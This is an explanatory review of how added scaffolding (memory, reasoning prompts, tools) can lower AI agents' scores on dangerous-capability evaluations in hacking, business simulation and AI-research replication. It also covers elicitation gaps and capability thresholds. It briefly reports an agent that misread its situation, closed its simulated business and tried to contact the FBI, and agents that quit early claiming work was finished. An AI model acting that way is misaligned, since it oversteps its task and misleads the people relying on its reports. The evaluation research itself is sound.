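# Interpreting scaffolding ablations that make agents worse at dangerous tasks

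## What are scaffolds, ablations and dangerous-capability tests?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools and carries out the actions it specifies. AI developers and government institutes run agents on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold, but the people who use it mostly want to know about the model.

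Reporting a model's score becomes awkward when a change to the scaffold lowers it. Suppose an agent solves 35% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent must find a secret string and a program checks the answer. A tester expects the agent to do better with a memory, a file where it can keep notes from one step to the next. With the memory added, the agent solves 20%. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, are the same in both runs. A safety report could give the model's score as 20%, 35%, or some higher figure. The true figure might be higher because a tester who guessed wrong about memory may have guessed wrong about other parts of the scaffold too.

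### One step of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing between calls. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it needs at least memory and tools to become an agent, and the most basic way to provide them is a loop.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes that loop for agents built from GPT-4 and Claude at METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of possible actions. If the goal is to summarise a file, the model might write a line of reasoning ("I should read the file first") and then a command that opens it. The scaffold picks the command out of the text, runs it on a virtual machine, and appends the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to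 the prompt. It then calls the model again with the longer prompt, and the model may return the summary. A hacking agent works the same way, but over hundreds of steps.

The growing prompt is the simplest kind of memory, but every model has a limit on how much text it can read at once. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped its earliest actions when it hit the limit, and saved long outputs to a file. Newer scaffolds do more. After each tool result, the one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks whether the accumulated text has passed a set length, and if so compacts it before the next call. It also keeps a memory across sessions, which it inserts into the opening instructions. So "adding memory" can mean several different changes, each of which alters the text the model reads at later steps, including steps where the old notes are useless or wrong.

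Many writers call the scaffold a harness. Some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the program that runs it, but the distinction rarely holds in practice because a running scaffold keeps rebuilding its own prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the words as near-synonyms. In that study, they cover both a scaffold of 100 lines of Python and a commercial product with its own permission system. An evaluation harness, by contrast, wraps a finished agent to run it against tasks and score the result.

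### Three scaffold designs

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the simple act-and-observe loop its usual name and a formal description. At step t the agent has a context

c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t−1), a(t−1), o(t)),

which is every observation o and action a so far, and it picks the next action with probability π(a(t) | c(t)). Yao and colleagues then enlarged the set of permitted actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a "thought". It does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation; it only lengthens the context on which later choices depend. That is all the reasoning part of ReAct amounts to, mechanically, and many scaffolds still use a plain version of it.

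A planner-then-executor scaffold separates planning from acting. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests a version in which the model first writes a plan without access to tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools.

Other designs use several copies of the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one named Triframe. Before every action, an advisor copy works out a strategy, several actor copies propose actions in parallel, and several rater copies compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the top-rated action, so a single step on the virtual machine takes many calls to the model. Designs with similar role names can work quite differently. Starace tried to imitate Triframe but built a planner that divides the task, an actor that does the pieces, and a rater that reviews progress and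 either calls for revision or declares the task finished. Starace renamed the design Planner-Actor-Rater because METR's raters instead vote on actions before they happen.

### Ablations and fair comparisons

An ablation compares the same agent with and without one part, keeping everything else unchanged. The ReAct paper contains an early one. Yao and colleagues ran PaLM-540B, a Google model, on two sets of questions with access to a simple Wikipedia search. They then ran it without the thoughts, and separately without the actions or the observations they returned. In the second case, the model reasoned from its own knowledge.

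| Version of the agent | Fact-checking (FEVER), % correct | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA), % exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReAct loop | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Without thoughts | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| Without actions and observations | 56.3 | 29.4 |

On fact-checking, both parts helped. On the multi-step questions, PaLM scored two points higher without Wikipedia than with it. That drop reflects how the model was connected to this search tool, not how much it knew. Testers have since seen similar drops on dangerous tasks.

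Comparing whole scaffolds isolates the effect of a single part less well than an ablation does, because two designs usually differ in more than one part. The tester still tries to keep the model, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring the same. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks. He planned three attempts at each question, used the official scoring program and left the models' extended reasoning mode off. The tools were not the same in all three scaffolds, however. The planner-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater agents had identical tools, including a web search and a text editor, while the ReAct agent kept the tools of its standard implementation, which had a web browser instead. A difference between the first two designs therefore comes from how they organise the work, but a difference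 between either of them and ReAct may come partly from the tools.

Testers also need to set the token budget carefully. This is the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that an agent may read and write before the test stops it. Some scaffolds need more tokens than others, so giving them all the same budget can be unfair. METR (2024), in its guidelines for testers, gives the example of an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes the task.

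METR found a possible case of this when it compared ReAct with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.5 and a budget of 8 million tokens. To see whether the budget was too small, METR plotted each agent's score at every smaller budget, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. The curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so a larger budget might have raised its score. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed, so the budget was probably not limiting the agent's score.

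### Why thresholds concern the most a model could do

In its early tests, METR gave four agents twelve tasks related to self-replication, meaning a system's ability to gain resources, copy itself and adapt. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that the results described the four agents they had built and set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because other people could fine-tune those models (train them further), write better scaffolds or build special tools for them.

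A recent test had the opposite outcome. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, and switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The successes show that the two newer models can do this under the test's conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do, because they cover only the attempts AISI made.

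A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The definition refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so the threshold applies to the model and its scaffold together.

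These are statements about what a model could do in the hands of someone who is not bound by the tester's choice of scaffold. A criminal group whose agent works badly with a memory will remove it. If a company releases a model widely, many thousands of users may try approaches that no evaluator had time to test. This is why testers use elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing power or fine-tuning. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as producing several answers and keeping the best one, and having copies of a model criticise each other. METR advises testers who have several versions of a scaffold to use whichever performs best, so the tester with the failed memory would go back to the version without it.

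OpenAI commits to testing with the best scaffolds available and with a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This means the model has been shown to reach that level of capability and may exceed it.

OpenAI followed this logic with Astra in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold when given the right tools and access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the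 Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Notation, and what "worse" means

Some notation keeps these quantities apart. Let S(m, h, b) be the expected success of model m in scaffold h with budget b, that is, the share of tasks the agent would solve on average over many repetitions. The scaffold h includes the prompts, the tools and any helper models. In the opening example the tester keeps m and b the same and changes only h:

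- without memory, S(m, h₁, b) = 0.35
- with memory, S(m, h₂, b) = 0.20

The effect of the memory is the difference between the two scores, a loss of 15 percentage points. These are expected values, which a real test only estimates. With 40 tasks, the scores would correspond to 14 and 8 solved. If the two scaffolds were equally good and the outcomes independent, chance would still produce a difference of at least six tasks in either direction about one time in six.

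The elicitation gap is the best success that the model could reach over all feasible scaffolds and budgets, minus the success that the tester measured:

elicitation gap = max S(m, h′, b′) − S(m, h, b), with the maximum over feasible h′ and b′.

If the tester reports 20%, the gap is at least 15 points, because the other scaffold is feasible. If the tester reports 35%, the gap could be zero or 40 points, and the tester cannot tell which from the two runs. The memory cannot have lowered the maximum, because trying another scaffold doesn't remove any of the existing options.

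What counts as "feasible" in that definition depends on whom the tester is worried about. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. Some could also fine-tune the model, for example if its developer publishes the weights. Fine-tuning produces a new model m′, so for those actors the maximum must cover the models they could make as well as h and b, and the gap either grows or stays the same.

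Starace computes a narrower quantity, the "scaffold gap", which is one model's highest accuracy minus its lowest across the three scaffolds tried. It measures how much the choice among those three matters. The scaffold gap can be small even when the elicitation gap is large, because all three scaffolds may be poor.

So far "worse" has meant solving fewer tasks, but it can also mean making less progress on the tasks that the agent fails. Kinniment and colleagues had a person grade each run as complete, partially complete or not complete, whereas a capture-the-flag task usually gives no credit until the agent finds the string. An agent that gets through nine-tenths of an attack therefore scores the same as one that gives up at the start, so a new memory component could help the agent get further without changing its score.

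An ablation may also leave the agent solving just as many tasks, but at a higher cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the cost-efficiency of one model on one benchmark can differ by a factor of 100 between scaffolds, and that a scaffold which helps one model may hinder another. Cost and success are linked through the budget, b. An agent whose memory doubles its token use may look unharmed under a generous budget but much weaker under a tight one. How reassuring the extra cost is depends on the attacker's resources, since doubling it might stop a hobbyist but would hardly affect a state.

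## On which dangerous tasks has extra scaffolding lowered the score?

Testers have recorded lower scores with extra scaffolding in hacking, running a small business and AI research. Much of the evidence comes from papers that introduce a new benchmark and compare scaffolds as a side experiment, with two or three models and a handful of runs. The drops are often too small to distinguish from chance, and in several cases the same addition raised another model's score.

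### A richer terminal for hacking agents

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The competitions had recorded how quickly the first human team solved each task, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into subtasks, short questions that lead step by step to the flag. They then reported three scores:

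- unguided success, the share of tasks the agent solves without seeing the subtasks
- guided success, the share it solves when it receives the subtasks in order
- the subtask score, the average share of subtasks it answers correctly, which gives credit for partial progress

In the standard scaffold, "structured bash", the model writes a reflection on the last result before each command, followed by a plan, a thought and a log of earlier commands. It sees only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, and it has 15 steps on an unguided task.

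Zhang and colleagues tried three scaffolding changes on two of the best models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The action-only version drops every field except the command. The pseudoterminal version keeps one terminal session open and passes the model's keystrokes to it, so the agent can, for example, start a program and keep typing into it. The third version adds web search. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and the best one counted.

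| Model and scaffold | Unguided success | Guided success | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, structured bash | 17.5% | 22.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, action-only | 12.5% | 15.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o, pseudoterminal | 10.0% | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o, web search | 15.0% | 20.0% | 42.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, action-only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 49.5% |
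| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 49.9% |

With the richer terminal, GPT-4o scored lower on all three measures. Claude solved one more task unguided and four more with guidance, including one that the first human team took just over two hours to solve. With web search, GPT-4o solved one fewer task in each mode and Claude solved one more. Subtask scores with web search changed in the opposite direction, rising slightly for GPT-4o and falling slightly for Claude, so whether a scaffold appears to help or hurt can depend on the measure reported.

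Removing the reflection and planning fields lowered the score in four of six comparisons (two models on three measures) and left it unchanged in one. In the sixth, GPT-4o's subtask score rose by 4.3 points.

How much weight can these numbers bear? GPT-4o's fall from 17.5% to 10.0% is a fall from seven tasks to four. Both scaffolds faced the same 40 tasks, so the informative ones are those that the agent solved in one scaffold and failed in the other. There must be at least three of these. The clearest possible case is that GPT-4o lost three tasks with the richer terminal and gained none. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all three go the same way is

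p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

This is the smallest p-value consistent with the result. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this lopsided if the scaffolds were equally good. If GPT-4o lost four tasks and gained one, the p-value would be 0.375. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which would take at least six tasks that all change in the same direction. Claude's gain of four guided tasks also misses that threshold, since its p-value is at least 0.125.

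GPT-4o's results also varied a good deal between attempts. With the standard scaffold and one attempt per task, its unguided success rate was 12.5% and its subtask score was 28.7%. Taking the best of three attempts raised these to 17.5% and 40.1%. The 11.4-point gain on subtasks was almost as large as the 13.0-point loss GPT-4o had with the richer terminal.

The agents' logs are better evidence that the pseudoterminal did some harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added complexity of a more expressive tool can cancel its benefit. The pseudoterminal runs a command only when the model ends it with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one attempt at a task, GPT-4o left out the newline and got no output. It took eight more steps to include one, then later left it out again. GPT-4o formatted every command correctly in another attempt at the same task, and Claude did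 so in all its runs.

GPT-4o failed to operate the terminal, which is weak evidence of how much it knew about hacking. A tester who read the logs could probably have recovered some of the loss with clearer instructions or a scaffold that handled the newline automatically.

### Written guidance and helper modules

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a more recent experiment that kept the agent's tools the same and varied how much written guidance it received. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times at each of four levels of guidance, for a total of 180 runs. The scaffold placed all the guidance in the prompt at the start, whereas many newer scaffolds let the model open a guide when it needs one.

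| Guidance in the prompt | Length in tokens | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Plus lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Plus a solving procedure and templates, without the lessons | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Everything, plus files explaining how to use it | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

Overall, the score was 8.9 points higher with the most guidance than with the least, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, and a test for a steady upward trend gives p = 0.25. The interval treats the two groups of runs as separate samples. Both groups contain the same 15 challenges, so pairing the runs by challenge might give a more precise estimate.

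The drop appears on a single sub-task. The agent failed all three runs with only the tool descriptions, solved two of three with the procedure and templates, and solved one of three with the full set, which also included lessons from earlier sessions. According to the original study, those lessons steered the agent towards a method that did not suit this problem. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets differ by only one successful run, and even three successes against none would only bring the p-value down to 0.1. Chacko and colleagues treat the case as an illustration. The agent with the full set still did better than the agent with no guidance, so the result is evidence against the extra lessons more than against guidance in general.

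Chacko and colleagues propose that the 36,000 tokens of advice made so little difference because good feedback from the environment does the same job as written guidance. They describe feedback by whether the same action always brings the same result, whether results arrive in a structured format, and how fast they arrive. In this study, the tools returned structured results and the agent learned within seconds whether an attempt had worked.

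If the hypothesis is right, guidance should help more when raw terminal text replaces the structured results, and guidance that contradicts the feedback should lower the score.

The rival explanation is that the challenges were too easy. An agent that solves 77.8% of its runs without help can gain at most 22.2 points. That leaves room for the average gain of 16.2 points that Chacko and colleagues cite from SkillsBench, a benchmark of written guidance on 84 tasks in 11 fields. But guidance may not have been able to help with the runs that the agent still failed. Chacko and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the two explanations, and they propose testing harder tasks while varying the guidance and the quality of feedback together. In SkillsBench, guidance lowered the score on 16 of the 84 tasks, which gives a rough idea of how common drops are outside hacking.

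Some additions help hacking agents a great deal. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. One module repairs the agent's faulty commands, and another cuts out repeated actions. The agent succeeded in 38 of 70 runs with neither module, 46 with only the repair module, 50 with only the repetition module, and 59 with both. If the runs were independent, a gap as wide as the one between 38 and 59 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

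This result is statistically far stronger than any of the drops in hacking described so far, but it comes from people presenting their own scaffold. Designers have good reason to keep the parts that help and discard the others before they publish, so ablations like this one probably make adding a part look more helpful than it would be for a tester.

In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five lightweight models on evading the security software that organisations install on their computers. They were not promoting any single scaffold. The value of a scaffold depended on the model, as it had for GPT-4o and Claude two years earlier. Raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before answering, did not reliably improve results either.

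### Hacking ability at the end of 2026

The Cybench scores are dated. In 2024, no agent in that study solved a task without guidance if the first human team to solve it had needed more than 11 minutes.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

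The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, the one that both Astra models compromised. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Some conditions favoured the attacker. Safeguards were disabled, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

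In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second evaluator, Irregular, also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite.

GPT-4o's trouble with a newline is therefore very weak evidence of what a hacking agent can do today. The newer results also limit what an ablation could detect, because a new part cannot raise the score of an agent that already succeeds in all 12 runs or lower the score of one that solves no Elite challenge. To see whether a part helps or hurts, a tester needs tasks that the agent solves some of the time.

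### A longer memory for a business agent

Besides hacking, evaluators worry about the ability to acquire money, which an AI system acting on its own would need in many imagined dangerous scenarios. Partly for this reason, Backlund and Petersson (2025) test in *Vending-Bench* whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a helper agent to fill the machine. Its score is its net worth at the end, normally after 2,000 messages.

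Backlund and Petersson kept the scaffold simple because they thought a more complex one might favour some models over others. At each step the model reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It can also save and look up notes in three kinds of database.

They then ran GPT-4o mini with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each. The agents with larger memories did worse. This ablation is cleaner than most others here because only the length of the history changed, and it is similar to the failed memory in the opening example.

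Five runs is a small sample for a task with such variable scores. In the main experiment with 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini ended with an average of $582, but only two of its five runs finished with more than the starting $500. One lucky run can change the order of the averages. If all five runs with the smaller memory beat all five with the larger one, an exact test would give p = 2/252, or about 0.008. That is unlikely when results vary this much, and Backlund and Petersson report no test of the difference.

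Their first explanation is that language models generally do worse as the text they read gets longer. All three versions used the note-taking tools about equally, though one might have expected the agents with short memories to keep better notes.

Backlund and Petersson then looked for a link between full memories and failing businesses across nine models, all with the 30,000-token history. If long inputs caused the failures, an agent should deteriorate while its history is still growing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they conclude that input length alone does not explain why agents break down.

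Many breakdowns began when the agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning of the expected date, although the goods came later that day. The helper then reported that it had nothing to stock, and the agent tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

These findings do not establish why GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000. The comparison across models held memory size constant, so it is evidence about why agents fail in general, and only indirect evidence about how a larger memory affects one of them. A longer history may keep more of the model's earlier failures in its context, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

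### Agents that replicate AI research

AI developers also test whether models can do AI research, because that ability might speed up the development of more capable systems. The best-supported drop in score comes from this field. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They proposed the benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agent has up to 12 hours to read a paper and write the code. The testers then run the code on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the result against a detailed checklist that the testers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The score is the weighted share of checklist requirements the agent meets, averaged over the papers.

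The standard scaffold, BasicAgent, is a simple loop with a terminal, a web browser and a tool for reading long files. It lets the model stop at any time. Starace and colleagues noticed in the logs that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either declaring the work finished or reporting a problem it could not solve. So they built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps. They ran three models in it.

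| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |

Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent raised the scores of the two OpenAI models, which had been giving up early, and lowered the score of Claude, which had not. Claude led o1 by about eight points in BasicAgent and trailed it by about eight in IterativeAgent. A developer who tested both models in only one of these scaffolds would have underestimated one of them.

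Claude's drop in score is larger than the usual variation between runs. The standard errors are 0.8 points for BasicAgent and 0.1 for IterativeAgent. If they reflect the spread over three runs of the whole benchmark, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Three runs are few for estimating a standard error as small as 0.1, but Claude's drop is still better supported than GPT-4o's loss of three hacking tasks.

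The experiment cannot show which change lowered the score, because IterativeAgent both changes the prompts and removes the option to stop. Starace and colleagues suspect the prompts, whose wording seems to suit OpenAI's models better. They expect that Claude might beat o1's higher score if a tester kept BasicAgent's prompts and only removed the option to stop. That would be a proper ablation, but they did not run it. They also say their scores are not an upper limit on what these models can do.

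Newer models also score higher with extra scaffolding on some tasks and lower on others. *SA-Bench* (2026) also tests whether agents can reproduce papers, and compares a basic agent with two richer scaffolds: PaperCoder, which turns papers into code, and OpenHands, a general platform for coding agents. On a paper labelled "voting-lb", Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.325 out of 1 with the basic agent and 0.226 with PaperCoder. On three other papers, PaperCoder raised its score by 0.07 to 0.11. It scored higher with OpenHands than with the basic agent on all four papers.

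The change in score with PaperCoder varied by model as well as by paper. On one of the papers where Claude scored higher with PaperCoder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 0.323 to 0.223. Claude also took more than three times as long with PaperCoder as with the basic agent on each of the four papers, including "voting-lb", where its score was lower. These comparisons are between whole scaffolds on single papers, and a gap of 0.1 on one paper could easily be chance.

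### Sign, size and certainty

The table shows how each score changed when the tester added scaffolding. The last column is about the direction of the change under that test's conditions.

| Source | Model | Addition | Change in score | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Richer terminal | −3 of 40 tasks unguided; −13.0 points on subtasks | Low from the task counts (p at least 0.25); the logs support some real harm |
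| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Richer terminal | +1 task unguided; +4 with guidance; −2.0 points on subtasks | Low |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reflection and planning fields | +2 tasks unguided; +3 with guidance; −4.3 points on subtasks | Low |
| Chacko and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All written guidance, against tool descriptions only | +8.9 points | Low; the interval includes zero |
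| Chacko and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All written guidance, against a narrower set, on one sub-task | −1 of 3 runs | Very low |
| *APT-Agent* | One agent | Two helper modules | +30 points | High, though the designers tested their own scaffold |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five lightweight models | A different scaffold | Depends on the model | Moderate for the general pattern |
| Backlund and Petersson | GPT-4o mini | Longer memory | Down | Low to moderate; five erratic runs for each size |
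| Starace and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No early stopping, new prompts | −4.9 points | Fairly high; the cause is unclear |
| Starace and colleagues | o1 | No early stopping, new prompts | +11.2 points | High |
| *SA-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PaperCoder in place of a basic agent | Up on three papers, down on one | Low for any single paper |

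## Why can memory, reasoning prompts or tools make an agent worse?

Memory, reasoning prompts and tools all change the text that the model reads before it picks its next action. The extra text can carry forward an earlier mistake or distract the model from an important fact. Researchers have isolated several such causes, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics, household simulations and customer service.

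### Long histories and stored mistakes

A memory that keeps more history gives the model more to read, and models often use long text badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length does harm by itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems, with the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with irrelevant essays. To check separately whether the model could still find the facts, they asked it to copy out the problem word for word. When filler stretched multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, copied 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

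Padding the prompts with blank space instead of essays also lowered many scores, though not all. With 30,000 blank tokens in the middle of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. These results come from 2024 models answering single questions. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) ran a similar test on agents by enlarging the environment around a task while keeping the task the same. Agents generally succeeded less often when they had more to read, and scaffolds that managed the context well recovered much of the loss.

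An agent with a longer context has usually also taken more steps, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates them by padding the agents' context in one condition and compressing it in another. Agents did worse in both than with their natural context. But padding didn't significantly change how fast success declined as tasks got longer, while compression made it decline faster. *ProgramDistill* (2026) provides similar evidence for coding agents. Their average score fell from 83.4% on the shallowest tasks to 23.1% on the deepest, and most of that drop remained when comparing only runs with contexts of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens.

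The content of an agent's history may matter more than its length. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), scaffolds that kept fewer traces of failed searches usually raised accuracy, but also led to more tool calls and more unfinished runs. The content of the history might also explain why the vending-machine agent did worse with a longer memory.

Memory that persists across tasks can make an agent repeat its mistakes. The scaffold may save a run in which the agent did badly, then retrieve it as an example when a similar task comes up. If the model imitates the example, the scaffold may save the new bad run too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* by changing only which runs entered the memory of agents built mainly on GPT-4o mini.

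| What the memory holds | Driving agent, success | Health-records agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of correct examples | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| The fixed set plus every run | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| The fixed set plus runs that matched the right answer | 50.9% | 38.9% |

The same memory mechanism therefore hurt or helped performance depending on the quality of its contents. A third agent, which detected network intrusions, scored about 60% whether it used the fixed set or saved every run.

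Many newer scaffolds store lessons that the model writes about its past runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that even correct experience can turn into bad lessons. They chose 19 abstract visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When GPT-5.4 wrote all the lessons at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The solutions were identical in both conditions, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

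Rewriting a stored lesson often removes the conditions under which it holds, and the model then applies it to the wrong problem. This may be what happened to the capture-the-flag agent whose stored lessons led it towards an unsuitable method. Stronger models can have this problem too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so memory was still a net benefit at the end of the test.

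Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the same memory design can have opposite effects on different models. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, ExpeL, a design that extracts rules from past runs, cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Gemma-4-31B's from 72.7% to 96.7%. Most of the memory designs in the paper helped the stronger models.

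Sometimes memory makes an agent worse because of a bug. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a terminal, describes a mismatch between two length settings that made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A tester who looked only at the score could mistake such a bug for a limit of the model.

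Some agents perform worse without memory. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a battery simulation round by round until it matches measurements. Without a record of earlier rounds, its average error rose from 3.33% to 32.94%.

### Reasoning prompts and overthinking

Telling a model to reason step by step helped a great deal when models would otherwise answer at once. Many models now reason without being told to, so the instruction adds less. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. The model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions when asked for only the final answer. A reasoning prompt improved on those replies by only 2.7 points. The same prompt improved by 16.0 points on answers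 that the researchers had begun for the model and cut off after a few words, which left it no room to reason.

A redundant instruction wastes tokens, but it does harm only if it also disturbs what the model already does well. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared prompts for Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics:

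- with the problem alone, it solved 83.8%
- with worked examples written by people, it solved at most 74.2%
- with worked examples that Mathstral itself had written, it solved between 81.6% and 83.6%

Examples that Mathstral wrote itself hardly lowered its score, so most of the loss came from having to follow somebody else's style and format. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training in reasoning, improved with the human examples, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. Mathstral's problem was with long, prescriptive help, since the short phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 86.1%.

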